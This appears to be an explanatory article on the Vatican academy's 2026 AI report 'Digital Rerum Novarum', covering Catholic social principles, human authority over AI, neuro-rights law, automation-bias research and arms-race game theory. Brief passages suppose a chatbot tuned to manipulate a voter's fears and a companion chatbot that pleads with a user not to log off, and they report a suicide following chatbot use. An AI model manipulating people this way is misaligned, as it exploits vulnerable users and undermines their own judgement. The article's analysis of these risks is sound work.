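# "Digital Rerum Novarum": the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences' 2026 report on artificial intelligence

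## The academy, the seminar and the report

"Digital Rerum Novarum" is a 14-page report on artificial intelligence that the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences released on 22 January 2026. The academy is a body of scholars that advises the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. The report grew out of a seminar at the Vatican on 16 and 17 October 2025, where about fifty experts discussed how AI affects war, work, politics, the environment and the human mind. The title refers to *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII's 1891 letter to the Church on labour and capital, written after factories had changed working life across much of Europe.

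### The academy and its authority

The academy's link to *Rerum Novarum* predates the debate about AI. In *Discours du Saint-Père Jean-Paul II aux participants à la session inaugurale*, John Paul II (1994) reminded the academy's first members that he had announced the plan for it in 1991, for the letter's centenary, because social questions were growing in scale.

In *Socialium Scientiarum*, the letter that founded the academy, John Paul II (1994) explained that the Church's first principles stay the same, but applying them depends on conditions that keep changing. The Church does not claim to have technical answers to economic and political problems, yet it feels bound to help with them, so it needs steady contact with the people who study them. The first article of the academy's statutes therefore gives it the task of promoting the social, economic, political and legal sciences, and so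 supplying material the Church can use to deepen and extend its social doctrine. The pope and bishops decide what use, if any, to make of the scholars' material.

The pope also names the academy's 20 to 40 members, who are chosen for their competence in a social science and without regard to their religion, according to an older profile of the Vatican's academies by The Holy See. Pope Francis, for example, named the German legal scholar Christoph Engel in 2019. The announcement by Engel's employer, Max Planck Institute's *Christoph Engel has been appointed member of the Pontifical Academy* (2019), adds that besides contributing to Church doctrine, the academy reflects on how that doctrine applies in present-day society. The seminar on AI fits that second task well. Sister Helen Alford, an English Dominican, has been president since 2023, and Cardinal Peter Turkson of Ghana has been chancellor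 since 2022, according to GCatholic's directory entry *Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences*.

An academy report is expert advice, not Church teaching. An encyclical, a letter from a pope to the whole Church, is among the most authoritative forms of papal teaching, and Catholics owe it serious assent. A doctrinal note from a Vatican department ranks lower, but it is still issued in the Church's name once the pope has approved it, as Francis did early in 2025 with *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. A Catholic can reject the academy's conclusions without dissenting from any teaching, and a government or company can ignore them without legal consequences. The academy's best route to influence is through the pope, who published his own encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), four months after the academy's report.

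People outside the Catholic Church may also have reason to consider the Vatican's advice on AI. In *Pope Leo's AI Moment*, an article for the magazine *Arc*, Turner quotes Philip Larrey, a philosopher at Boston College who has worked on AI for thirty years. Larrey thinks that national interests make worldwide agreement on the ethics of AI nearly impossible, and that the Vatican is the only state without a special interest of its own. That seems right about commercial and military interests, since the Vatican has no AI industry to protect and no military rival to outbuild. But the Church does have a stake in the debate, because it runs schools and hospitals across the world and holds firm views about what a human being is that many governments and developers don't share. It also has no means of making anyone follow its advice.

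### *Rerum Novarum* and a pope's name

The Latin title means "of new things". Leo XIII wrote about industrial workers, and he defended private property as a natural right against the socialists of his day. He argued that a worker who saves wages and buys land has only changed the form of those wages, so abolishing ownership would rob the workers it was supposed to help. He also denied, against employers, that a wage is just merely because both sides agreed to it. In his view, a worker who accepts bad terms because the alternative is worse has suffered a kind of force, so justice requires a wage that is at least enough for a thrifty worker to live on.

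Leo XIII concluded that workers may form associations to defend themselves. He also argued that the state should protect the poor in particular, since the rich have other means of protection, and that it may intervene over working hours, rest days and child labour. Turner quotes him as blaming "the hardheartedness of employers and the greed of unchecked competition". *Rerum Novarum* set limits that any economy ought to respect. It did not propose an economic plan or draft laws, and it left lawmakers and unions to work out the rest.

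Anyone who hopes for a "digital" *Rerum Novarum* has to consider both the original's very high reputation inside the Church and its practical success, which is more open to question. John Paul II said the encyclical began the process of reflection from which Catholic social teaching, the Church's body of principles on society, the economy and politics, gradually took shape. In the *U.S. Catholic* article *Century-old ‘Rerum Novarum’ is still a guide to just labor*, Hunter (2024) complained that society had still not put the encyclical's principles of labour justice into practice.

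Leo XIV made the link to AI on 10 May 2025, within days of his election as pope, when he explained to the cardinals why he had taken the name. According to Catholic World Report, which quotes the address, he said the Church was offering its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI, which bring new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

The parallel is weaker than it looks, though. Leo XIII wrote about what factory owners owed their workers. Paolo Carozza, a law professor at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana and a member of the academy, told Turner that for Leo XIV the stake is "our understanding of the human being". Carozza worries that AI is influencing, displacing and in the worst case manipulating people's reason, judgement and sense of what is true. Fair wages don't address that, so if he is right, the 1891 letter is a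 good model for responding to AI's effects on jobs but a poor one for its effects on how people think.

### The principles

The second chapter of Leo XIV's encyclical sets out the tradition's main ideas, starting from the dignity of the person and going on to the common good, the universal destination of goods, subsidiarity, solidarity, social justice and integral human development. These are technical terms, and several have narrower or stranger meanings than the everyday words suggest.

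**Human dignity** is the worth that every person has simply as a person. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV calls it "a gift that precedes and transcends each person", which means that it does not depend on abilities, wealth, position or even moral conduct. On the Catholic account, people therefore lose none of their worth when a machine outperforms them, as they would if worth depended on ability.

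The Second Vatican Council, the worldwide assembly of Catholic bishops, defined the **common good** in 1965 as, roughly, the social conditions that allow groups and individuals to reach their fulfilment more fully. This is different from the sum of individual gains. A technology could raise average income while wrecking the shared supply of reliable information. An economist adding up incomes would miss that loss, but someone judging by the common good would count it, because reliable information is one of those shared conditions.

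In 1987 John Paul II described **solidarity** as a firm and lasting determination to commit oneself to the common good, rather than a feeling, because everyone is responsible for everyone. Solidarity creates duties towards strangers, including people in countries that neither build AI systems nor profit from them.

**Subsidiarity** is a rule about who should decide. In Pius XI's classic statement of 1931, a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself, and should help the smaller one where it needs help. People often quote only the first half, as an argument against central government, but the rule can also move decisions upwards. For example, a village school and its parents should decide whether the school uses a chatbot. No town, and probably no single state, can control an autonomous weapon that crosses borders, so under subsidiarity a higher authority should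 deal with it.

The **universal destination of goods** is the principle that the goods of the earth exist for everyone. Private property is legitimate as a means to that end, so the right to own does not extend to leaving others without the necessities of life. Leo XIII mostly emphasized the right to own, while later popes put more emphasis on its limits. The principle was developed with land and food in mind. Anyone who wants to apply it to AI has to ask whether it also covers data, computing power and trained models, which people make rather than find in nature.

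**Social justice** concerns institutions rather than individual conduct. A society's laws and distribution of power can make it unjust even when nobody in it is behaving badly. **Integral human development**, the last phrase in the seminar's full title, is the development of every person and of the whole person, spiritual and social as well as material. John Paul II traces it to Paul VI, who proposed it in 1967 to counter a purely economic view of progress in poor countries. Cory Andrew Labrecque, a bioethicist at Université Laval in Quebec, similarly told Turner that the Church considers something progress only if it contributes to human solidarity.

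One objection is that principles this broad settle very little. Supporters and opponents of a universal basic income can both appeal to solidarity, and both sides of an argument about a world regulator for AI can appeal to subsidiarity. Carozza makes a version of this objection himself. He told Turner that the principles were true and valuable, but stated "at a level of generality that made it hard to apply them". He wanted scholars to find out what the principles imply for technology, and the Church to learn from what is happening in society and revise its understanding of what its own teaching requires. John Paul II had founded the academy for that sort of exchange. Because the principles are so general, any concrete proposal also depends mostly on claims about how AI and institutions behave, which theologians have no special advantage in judging.

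### The seminar

The academy met at its seat, the Casina Pio IV, a sixteenth-century villa in the Vatican gardens. Notre Dame Law School co-sponsored the event, whose full title was "Digital Rerum Novarum: Artificial Intelligence for Peace, Social Justice, and Integral Human Development". Carozza and Gustavo Béliz, a former Argentine justice minister who belongs to the academy, were principal organisers. Carozza, Alford and Turkson gave the opening remarks. *Digital Rerum Novarum* (2025), a summary in the repository of Brazil's Getulio Vargas Foundation, describes the aim as responding to the Church's appeal to create and use AI in ways that benefit everyone, with particular attention to vulnerable and marginalised people.

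The academy had already held a conference on robotics and AI in 2019, jointly with the older Pontifical Academy of Sciences, and another AI meeting in March 2025. Planning for the seminar was under way before Leo XIV became pope, and Carozza told Turner that the election gave "what we were already doing" an added dimension. In his *Message of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Second Annual Conference*, Leo XIV (2025) told a Rome meeting on AI, ethics and corporate governance in June 2025 that the Church wished to contribute to a "serene and informed discussion" of the questions AI raises. The seminar's organisers worked from this message, and its participants took up that aim in October.

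Notre Dame Law School's *Notre Dame Faculty Contribute to Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican* gives the fullest account of the programme. The organisers grouped the sessions under four themes: what Catholic social teaching has to offer now that AI is here, regulation and governance across borders, the use of AI to help people live together in harmony, and work and "integral ecology". Integral ecology is Pope Francis's term for treating environmental and social problems as one problem, which explains why the last theme covered both jobs and the electricity use of data centres.

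The panels were more specific. Carozza chaired one on international standards and governance for responsible AI and sat on another on AI for integral human development. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer, spoke on governing the risks of AI as a weapon and argued for turning military AI from attack to defence. The theologian Paul Scherz and the bioethics scholar Carter Snead were on a panel about "cognitive integrity", the protection of people's thinking from interference. Snead argued that law should start from the fact that human beings have bodies and so depend on one another. Lisa Schirch, who studies peacebuilding, and the computer scientist Tim Weninger spoke on social peace in digital networks, and the computer scientist Nitesh Chawla spoke on sustainable AI. Turner also mentions a session on human dignity in the digital age, where Labrecque spoke.

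The participants came from many disciplines. Notre Dame Law School lists theologians, philosophers, economists, social scientists, technologists and policymakers, and Turner also mentions think tanks and the technology industry. The range of institutions was narrower, with nine of the roughly fifty participants coming from Notre Dame, a co-sponsor. The university's account probably makes the group look more American than it was, because universities tend to write about their own people. Still, most of what the public knows about the arguments made there comes from those nine or from interviews with people close to them. There is much less public record of participants from elsewhere, especially those from industry.

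Carozza told Turner that the organisers looked for a middle way between a "naive celebration of techno-utopianism" and the claim that technology will lead to human extinction. This choice affects substance as well as tone, because many AI researchers regard extinction as a real possibility, and a meeting that treats the idea as an extreme is unlikely to spend its two days on how to prevent it. O'Connell, who was present, used stronger language in her comments to Notre Dame Law School after the event. She spoke of the "planet-ending, humanity-ending potential of AI", but she was referring to weapons and war, not to a system that escapes its makers.

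The speakers seem to have agreed on some points. They discussed an AI arms race as something that already exists, whatever governments call it. According to Notre Dame Law School, they also stressed that humans must always keep final authority over how AI is used and governed. The meeting also led to a Latin American network for AI research and collaboration.

### The report and the Joint Statement

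The report followed three months later. At 14 pages, it is short for a meeting with at least seven panels. About two pages per panel is enough to state positions and give brief reasons, but hardly enough to draft treaty clauses or cost a social programme. Under the academy's statutes, the report is addressed first to the Church.

Neither Notre Dame Law School nor Turner mentions the January document, so their accounts don't show who drafted it or whether the participants had to approve it. They record what individual speakers argued in October. A proposal known only from those accounts is best credited to the person who made it, or otherwise to the seminar. The fifty experts there would not have agreed on everything, and hosting the seminar did not make an argument by O'Connell or Schirch the academy's position.

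Turner writes that the seminar closed with a statement on AI ethics signed by the participants, but the line Turner quotes from it comes from a different document, a joint statement signed at a summit in Rome. The line is about people of faith, "who number more than 6 billion worldwide", and their duty to keep AI safe, ethical and under human control. The American Security Foundation organised both the summit and the joint statement. On 23 October 2025 the Ethics and Public Policy Center in Washington (EPPC, 2025) announced that its president, Ryan Anderson, and Snead, one of its fellows, had signed the statement at the summit. The announcement includes the same sentence, identical except for the dashes. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* also prints the sentence, among long extracts from what it calls the Joint Statement on Ethics and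 Artificial Intelligence.

The mix-up is easy to understand. The summit took place in the week after the seminar, and on 21 October its participants met in a hall at the Vatican's own German college (Deseret News, 2025). Snead attended both events. The *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (Rome Summit on AI Ethics, 2025) also borrows Leo XIV's phrase about a "serene and informed" conversation, which had served as the seminar's charge. Calvin University's library catalogue even lists the statement's publisher as "Vatican/Rome Summit on AI Ethics", though it credits the text to Jewish and Christian religious leaders.

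Turner was very likely working from the Joint Statement, because she describes the statement as calling for accuracy, transparency and security, three of the Joint Statement's five principles. Her quotation is therefore no evidence of what the seminar's participants signed. But Carozza told her that the statement was a useful summary of what the seminar had discussed, which would be an odd thing to say about another group's declaration. Perhaps the seminar did have a closing text of its own.

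The academy's report is a separate document from the Joint Statement. The academy released the report in January 2026 as the product of its own seminar. The Joint Statement dates from October 2025, and most of its signatories came from outside the Catholic Church. Among the signatories, Christian Daily names Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals in the United States, the Israeli philosopher Micah Goodman and Rabbi David Bashevkin. According to the National Association of Evangelicals, participants at a later summit in Athens reaffirmed the statement's five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity together with the common good.

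The Joint Statement and the seminar should be kept apart mainly because they set different conditions on AI. The Joint Statement draws what it calls a moral red line. In the extracts that Christian Daily prints, it says nobody should develop superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until people agree that it is safe and controllable and the wider public wants it. According to Notre Dame Law School, the seminar's speakers held that humans must keep final authority over AI, which is a condition on how people use and govern the technology rather than on whether they build it. A developer could accept the speakers' position and keep building larger systems without a pause.

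## Human dignity, human authority and the protection of the mind

The seminar's speakers agreed that humans must always keep final authority over AI. The Vatican's doctrinal note *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) had set out most of the reasoning for this nine months earlier. It starts from the worth of a person and reasons towards who should be responsible for what a machine does. Some steps in this argument depend on Catholic theology much more than others.

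### From dignity to authority

The note bases human dignity on the belief that God created people in his own image. It says people keep their full worth even when they can't use their abilities, and gives the examples of an unborn child, an unconscious person and an older person who is suffering. It contrasts this with a "functionalist" view, which values people for the work they can do. On that view, a system that outperformed everyone would have a good claim to be in charge, so the note's account of dignity removes one argument for handing authority to machines.

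But dignity alone doesn't explain why people should be in charge, since a newborn baby has full dignity and no authority over anything.

The missing premise is that humans are moral agents and machines are not. In the note's sense, a moral agent acts freely, accepts the consequences and can listen to conscience. If a hospital's software wrongly refuses someone a treatment, a person has to answer for the mistake because the software can't. The note therefore holds that ultimate responsibility should rest with human decision-makers, with accountability at each stage of a decision. It leaves the last step mostly unstated, which is that whoever carries the responsibility also needs the authority, because it would be unfair to blame people for decisions they had no power to change.

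Dignity doesn't depend on ability, but authority seems to, because it rests on moral agency, which looks like an ability. A critic can therefore ask what would happen if a machine acquired moral agency. The Catholic answer is that freedom and conscience belong to a kind of being, a unity of body and soul, so a machine couldn't gain them by performing better. This answer is consistent, but people who don't believe in souls have no obvious reason to accept it.

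Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, says in Rome Call's *Archbishop Pegoraro* that innovation must not reduce a person to "a function, a data point, or a performance", and that AI can help but cannot decide by itself what is right. On this view, a system could wrong a job applicant even when it reaches the correct result, because no person has considered the applicant.

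"Final authority" can also mean two different things: that a person approves each decision, which is what people usually have in mind when they discuss weapons, or that people choose what AI systems are for and can change them or switch them off. Leo XIV seems to favour the broader meaning. In the Holy See's text of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he wants human intelligence, "with its conscience and freedom", to guide technical innovation and set its limits. In *Report from the Vatican*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) quotes a speech of 30 October 2026 in which the pope gave people the responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" applications of AI. A government could do all of that without anyone approving individual decisions.

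### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The Vatican note supports its claim that machines lack moral agency by arguing that the word "intelligence" has two meanings. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 workshop that launched AI research, defined the field's aim as making machines behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. This definition is functional, meaning that it depends only on results. The Turing test is functional too, since a machine passes if people can't tell its behaviour from a human's.

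The note describes human intelligence as involving the whole person. It draws on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas's distinction between reason, which works through a problem step by step, and intellect, which grasps a truth directly. It also counts willing, loving and choosing as part of being rational, and says people develop their intelligence through bodily experiences such as being ill, reconciling after a quarrel or watching a sunset. AI does not have these experiences and learns instead from records of them. The note therefore calls AI a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

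Parts of the note are dated. It describes current systems as mostly "narrow AI" built for specific tasks, which was already a poor description of general-purpose chatbots when the note came out. It also says AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves open whether it could later. Leo XIV is more careful in the encyclical, where he warns that any statement about AI may quickly go out of date.

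The note also claims that AI can perform tasks but cannot think. Many philosophers of mind would reply that thinking is a kind of information processing, so a system that reliably reasons to new and true conclusions is thinking, whatever it is made of. The note's richer definition of intelligence doesn't refute them, because it mostly shows that the Church uses the word for something else.

The case for human authority requires only the modest claim that an AI system can't take responsibility, since it can't make amends to the person it harmed or bear a penalty in the way a person does. Someone who believes that present systems think very well can still accept this.

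### Influence, displacement and manipulation

Holding final authority does little good if people can no longer judge for themselves. When Carozza described this worry to Turner, he ranked the effects from mildest to strongest as influence, displacement and manipulation.

Someone deciding how to vote on a local tax could meet all three. If the voter asks a chatbot for the arguments on each side and then thinks them over, the chatbot has influenced the vote. If the voter asks which way to vote and follows the answer, the chatbot has displaced the voter's judgement, even if the answer was honest and sensible. If somebody has tuned the chatbot to favour one side and it exploits the voter's particular fears, the chatbot is manipulating the voter.

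The three call for different responses. Influence is not wrong in itself, since books and friends influence people too, but it matters whether people can notice and weigh it. Displacement is largely a matter of habit and can happen with nobody at fault. Catholic News Service's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* reports that Leo XIV described this habit in a January 2026 message, warning of a "naively uncritical reliance" on AI as an all-knowing friend and an oracle for every kind of advice. Manipulation is the degree that law can most easily address, because someone is responsible for it.

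Labrecque, the bioethicist, told Turner that the first thing the Church will ask about a tool is "are you replacing invaluable human acts, or are you assisting them?" This test for displacement depends on the word "invaluable", since a washing machine completely replaces a human act and hardly anyone regrets it. Before applying the test, people have to agree on which acts matter in themselves and which are just chores, and Labrecque's question doesn't settle that.

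In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) makes a similar distinction without theology. He argues that the industry makes a basic design error when it tries to mimic human intelligence, and that it should build tools that extend what people can do. He objects to replacing people because it concentrates wealth, so his distinction applies to any job, even a dull one, while Labrecque's applies only to acts that people have reason to keep doing themselves.

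### A chatbot as a companion

Companion chatbots are a good case for Labrecque's test because friendship is one of the clearest examples of an invaluable act. The Vatican note says friendships and other relationships help people become who they are meant to be. It also says AI can only simulate empathy, because real empathy means grasping what another person is living through, including what their silences mean.

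A widower who has fallen out with his daughter might talk to a chatbot every evening. If he uses it to rehearse a difficult phone call to her and then makes the call, the chatbot has assisted a human act. If he stops answering her calls because the chatbot is more patient and never brings up the past, it has replaced the act. He may be using the same product in both cases, perhaps even with the same settings.

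The test therefore applies to how a product is used rather than to the product itself. This is a problem for regulators, who can't observe how the widower uses his companion at home, but they can examine its design. A company can build a companion that encourages him to ring his daughter, or one that pleads with him to stay whenever he tries to log off, and the second design pushes any user towards replacement.

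The test is hardest to apply in a third version, in which the widower has nobody to ring, so the chatbot isn't replacing anyone's company. The note urges people to console the suffering, which suggests that a neighbour ought to visit him. That is good advice for the neighbour, but it doesn't help the widower decide whether to open the app tonight. Much depends on whether the comfort he gets makes him less likely to look for company later, which only evidence can settle.

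The stakes are higher for children. The note warns that children who get used to chatbots may come to treat people in the same transactional way and see teachers as dispensers of information. Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV calls on Catholics to lead in ethical AI development* (2025) reports that Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, spoke to robotics and AI experts at a conference in Rome. One death can't show how often companion chatbots do harm, but it is a reason not to rely on young users to notice when a chatbot has stopped helping.

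The note also has a simpler rule that nobody should misrepresent an AI as a person, and it calls doing so to defraud people a grave wrong. Regulators can enforce the rule by requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI. This wouldn't help the widower much, since he already knows he is talking to one.

### The argument from embodiment

Snead's argument at the seminar, which started from the human body, gives a different reason to think a chatbot can't stand in for a friend. He described it to Notre Dame Law School as "an anthropology of embodiment", a framework for protecting people and helping them flourish through love and friendship.

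Snead had made the underlying argument in *What It Means to Be Human* (2020), a book about American bioethics law. People depend on others most in infancy, in illness and usually in old age, and they survive because others care for them without expecting an equal return. Laws written as if everyone were an independent chooser don't account for this dependence, and they serve people worst when those people are weakest.

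The argument applies fairly directly to AI. A company that offers a companion chatbot will usually point out that the user agreed to the terms. For Snead, that agreement doesn't settle the matter, because a law built around free choice protects lonely or frightened people badly. A chatbot also needs nothing from the user, while people learn to care for each other partly by doing things like bringing soup to a sick friend.

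Snead's starting point is easier to share than the note's, because anyone can observe that people are dependent, whether or not they believe in God. But people's need for embodied care doesn't imply that help without a body is harmful. A shy teenager may get real help from a book whose author died centuries ago. The argument does support a narrower conclusion, that a society shouldn't let chatbots take over the care of its dependent members because they're cheaper than nurses.

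### Neuro-rights

Neuro-rights are an attempt to protect the mind by law. The Vatican note mentions them only in passing, as a recent part of the human rights tradition that dignity supports. Legal protection of the mind is most developed for neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or alter nervous system activity.

Some of these devices are medical, such as brain implants that can ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and brain-computer interfaces that let some paralysed people control machines. Others are consumer goods. Cyprus Mail's *A new frontier of data privacy in the US* (2024) lists meditation apps that read brain signals, headphones that track attention, and a wristband that Meta tested for controlling augmented-reality displays with nerve signals. AI matters because raw brain signals are noisy, and software has to turn them into guesses about what someone feels or intends.

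Chile was the first country to put such protection into its constitution. The 2021 amendment requires technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and tells lawmakers to protect especially brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the change, then tested it. He bought a headset from Emotiv, an American company, and found that Emotiv kept recordings of his brain activity on its servers. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for him and ordered the company to delete his data. It held that buying a device was not consent to research on the recordings.

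UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global standard on neurotechnology in November 2025. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* explains that the standard isn't legally binding but is meant to guide states, companies and research bodies. A UNESCO brochure sets out its main demands. Employers may use neurotechnology only after consulting workers, who must actively opt in and be able to leave at any time. Schools shouldn't use it to boost the performance of healthy children. Governments must not use it for social control.

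The standard also covers data from outside the nervous system that reveal mental states, such as eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance. It recommends that governments deal with recommender systems, nudging, and marketing to people while they sleep.

In the United States, states have moved faster than Congress to protect neural data. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five state laws by mid-2026. The Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026) describes the first four, and the fifth is the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Delaware has since added a sixth, reported in Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026).

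| State | Signed | Data covered | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | April 2024 | Measurements of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves | Treats neural data as sensitive, within a category limited to data for identifying people |
| California | September 2024 | The same, but nothing inferred from other information | Lets people request, correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale |
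| Montana | May 2025 | The same, but not physical effects such as pupil size or breathing rate | Extends the state's protections for genetic data |
| Connecticut | June 2025 | Measurements of the brain and spinal cord only | Requires consent |
| Vermont | May 2026 | No definition yet | Lists six rights and sets no penalties |
| Delaware | September 2026 | Neural data, and inferences that reveal sensitive facts | Requires opt-in consent from January 2027 |

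The definitions affect which devices and uses each law covers. A wristband that reads nerve signals would probably fall under California's law but not Connecticut's. Colorado's rule may not cover a company that reads brain signals to measure a customer's mood without intending to identify anyone.

Vermont's law is the closest to a charter of neuro-rights. It recognises rights to mental privacy, to freedom of thought, to fair treatment in how companies develop and apply neurotechnology, and to change one's mind about using it. It also recognises protection from unauthorised interference with brain activity and unauthorised changes to the mental functions that make up personality. But it has no means of enforcement, so for now it offers little practical help to a Vermonter whose headset maker sells recordings of their brain activity. Under the law, an advisory council is to propose definitions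 and further protections by January 2027.

### Do people need new rights?

Sceptics object that human rights law already protects the brain through the rights to privacy and freedom of thought, even though neither right mentions it. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz (2022) argued in *Novel Neurorights* that lawmakers should not adopt the proposed rights, because they would weaken human rights by multiplying them and because their supporters overstate how special the brain is.

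Rafael Yuste, the neuroscientist who co-founded the Neurorights Foundation, replies that the brain is special. He told The Record that it generates all mental activity, so anyone who could decode it could decode a person's memories, personality and emotions, and even what is unconscious. A full recording of the brain, if anyone could read it, would leave nothing private, whereas a leaked bank statement exposes one part of someone's life.

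That argument is powerful, but it concerns a technology that mostly doesn't exist yet, since a consumer headset picks up far less than a person's memories. State laws also tend to support Bublitz. California, Colorado, Montana and Connecticut all added neural data to existing privacy statutes without creating a new kind of right. The UNESCO standard rests on existing human rights law. Even Chile's Supreme Court relied on the ordinary right to privacy alongside the new protection of the brain. Lawmakers seem to have needed a clear definition, because companies could otherwise argue that the old ones didn't cover brain recordings.

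Privacy law does have one gap, though, because it controls what information is taken from a person's mind but does little about outside influences on it. Vermont's rights against interference with the brain and changes to personality are meant to fill that gap, and they are probably the best case for new rights.

The bigger weakness is that neuro-rights mostly don't cover the danger that worried Carozza. A chatbot can flatter a user into a false belief using only what the user types, and none of the four older state laws would treat that text as neural data. The Neurorights Foundation advises states to exclude data that sensors gather from outside the nervous system, because those data are less sensitive and because the companies that collect them would fight the bill. That is sensible advice for passing laws, but it means the laws that pass most easily protect against the rarer threat. Delaware's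 approach, which covers inferences that reveal sensitive facts, looks more promising, and so does UNESCO's concern with recommender systems.

### How much of this depends on theology?

Leo XIV wants to keep the ethics of AI tied to theology. LaPresse's *Church, Pope called to respond to digital challenges as well* (2025) reports that he told a seminar of theologians in September 2025 that an exclusively ethical approach to AI is not enough, because ethics needs an account of what a human being is. Someone who rejects the Catholic account might therefore expect to reject the ethics based on it.

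In practice, much of the argument holds without religious belief. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 affirms the equal dignity of all people without saying where it comes from, and most people who have never read a catechism would agree that a severely disabled child is worth as much as a professor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* describes the encyclical as updating and anchoring international norms, which a government can accept on legal grounds alone. UN News (2025) quotes a secular version of the argument for human control, that people must direct these technologies because "we are the ones who are producing them".

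But the secular reasons are weaker in one respect, because they mostly support human authority only as long as it does some good, such as catching errors or keeping power answerable to the public. If a machine made much better decisions than any judge or doctor, and other machines could check it reliably, someone who cares only about results might conclude that human authority did more harm than good. In the Catholic view, human authority would still be necessary, because a machine is not the kind of thing that can hold responsibility. Believers and non-believers can therefore agree about nearly all present systems and still disagree about future ones. They may also disagree about whether an AI could ever have moral standing of its own, a possibility the note leaves little room for.

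### When people approve whatever the system suggests

A more practical worry is that people may formally keep final authority but rarely use it. Hiring is a good case to examine, because employers often say that software only makes recommendations and a person decides.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people who chose between job candidates of different races for 16 occupations. Some saw recommendations from a simulated AI, which the researchers had made biased in some trials. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, people picked candidates from each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. Participants were free to ignore the recommendations, so they had final authority in the narrow sense, but this did very little to protect candidates from the AI's bias.

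Expertise only partly protects people from following an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from about 80% to 20%.

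Relying on AI may also weaken the skills people need to overrule it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the drop.

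The two experiments supplied wrong suggestions on purpose, so they don't show that people are foolish to follow AI advice. If a real system is right more often than its user, following it will usually give better results than second-guessing it, but then human approval adds little. As the system improves, people get less practice at catching its mistakes, and their approval increasingly serves to determine whom to blame.

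The Vatican note addresses part of the problem by warning people against depending too much on AI for decisions and holding those who use AI responsible for the power they delegate to it. A warning is unlikely to be enough against effects this large. Organisations can do more by changing the work itself. They can ask staff to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, or insert cases with known errors to check that staff are paying attention. Airports already run such checks by projecting images of fake weapons onto baggage screens.

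This evidence is a weaker objection to the broader kind of authority, which doesn't depend on a tired person noticing a mistake. An employer can compare a sample of the system's rejections with independent human decisions, and stop using the system if its rejections look unfair. The new Delaware laws also give people the right to opt out when companies use protected data in automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing, and they narrow an exemption for employee data that often feeds into AI résumé screeners. Opting out helps only if the recruiter who takes over doesn't look at the machine's score.

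If a company gives a recruiter 300 applications an hour to approve, the recruiter can't properly consider any of them. Most of the blame for bad decisions then belongs to the managers who chose the system and set the pace, under the note's principle that responsibility follows delegated power.

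## The AI arms race and binding international rules

In an AI arms race, each state or company builds more powerful systems for fear of falling behind. According to PC Gamer's *Catholic church calls for a global AI regulatory framework*, which drew on Vatican News, the seminar's participants wanted to halt this race, in line with Leo XIV's call for the "audacity of disarmament". They proposed merging today's scattered efforts at AI regulation into one global framework with binding rules, a means of enforcing them and the support of the big technology companies. Microsoft sent a speaker to the seminar, but Google, Meta and Apple did not attend.

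States are competing over weapons and companies over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The two races overlap because armies buy the companies' models. But weapons treaties bind governments, while product regulation binds firms, so the success of one is only weak evidence that the other would work.

### Why nobody wants to stop first

The case for binding rules rests on a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by carrying on. Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to restrain their military AI or race to improve it. The table gives A's result first and B's second, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

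| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A and B both hold back, they save money and run less risk of an accidental war, so each gets a payoff of 3. If only A races, A gains military superiority and gets 4, while B is exposed and gets 1. If both race, they spend heavily, neither gets ahead, and each gets 2.

Government A does better by racing, whatever government B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. This can happen even if neither government is aggressive or foolish.

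If A and B promise each other to stop, the numbers in the table stay the same. Each state can still gain by cheating if it trusts its rival, and has to race to avoid getting 1 if it doesn't. The Soviet Union cheated in this way after joining the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. It secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years.

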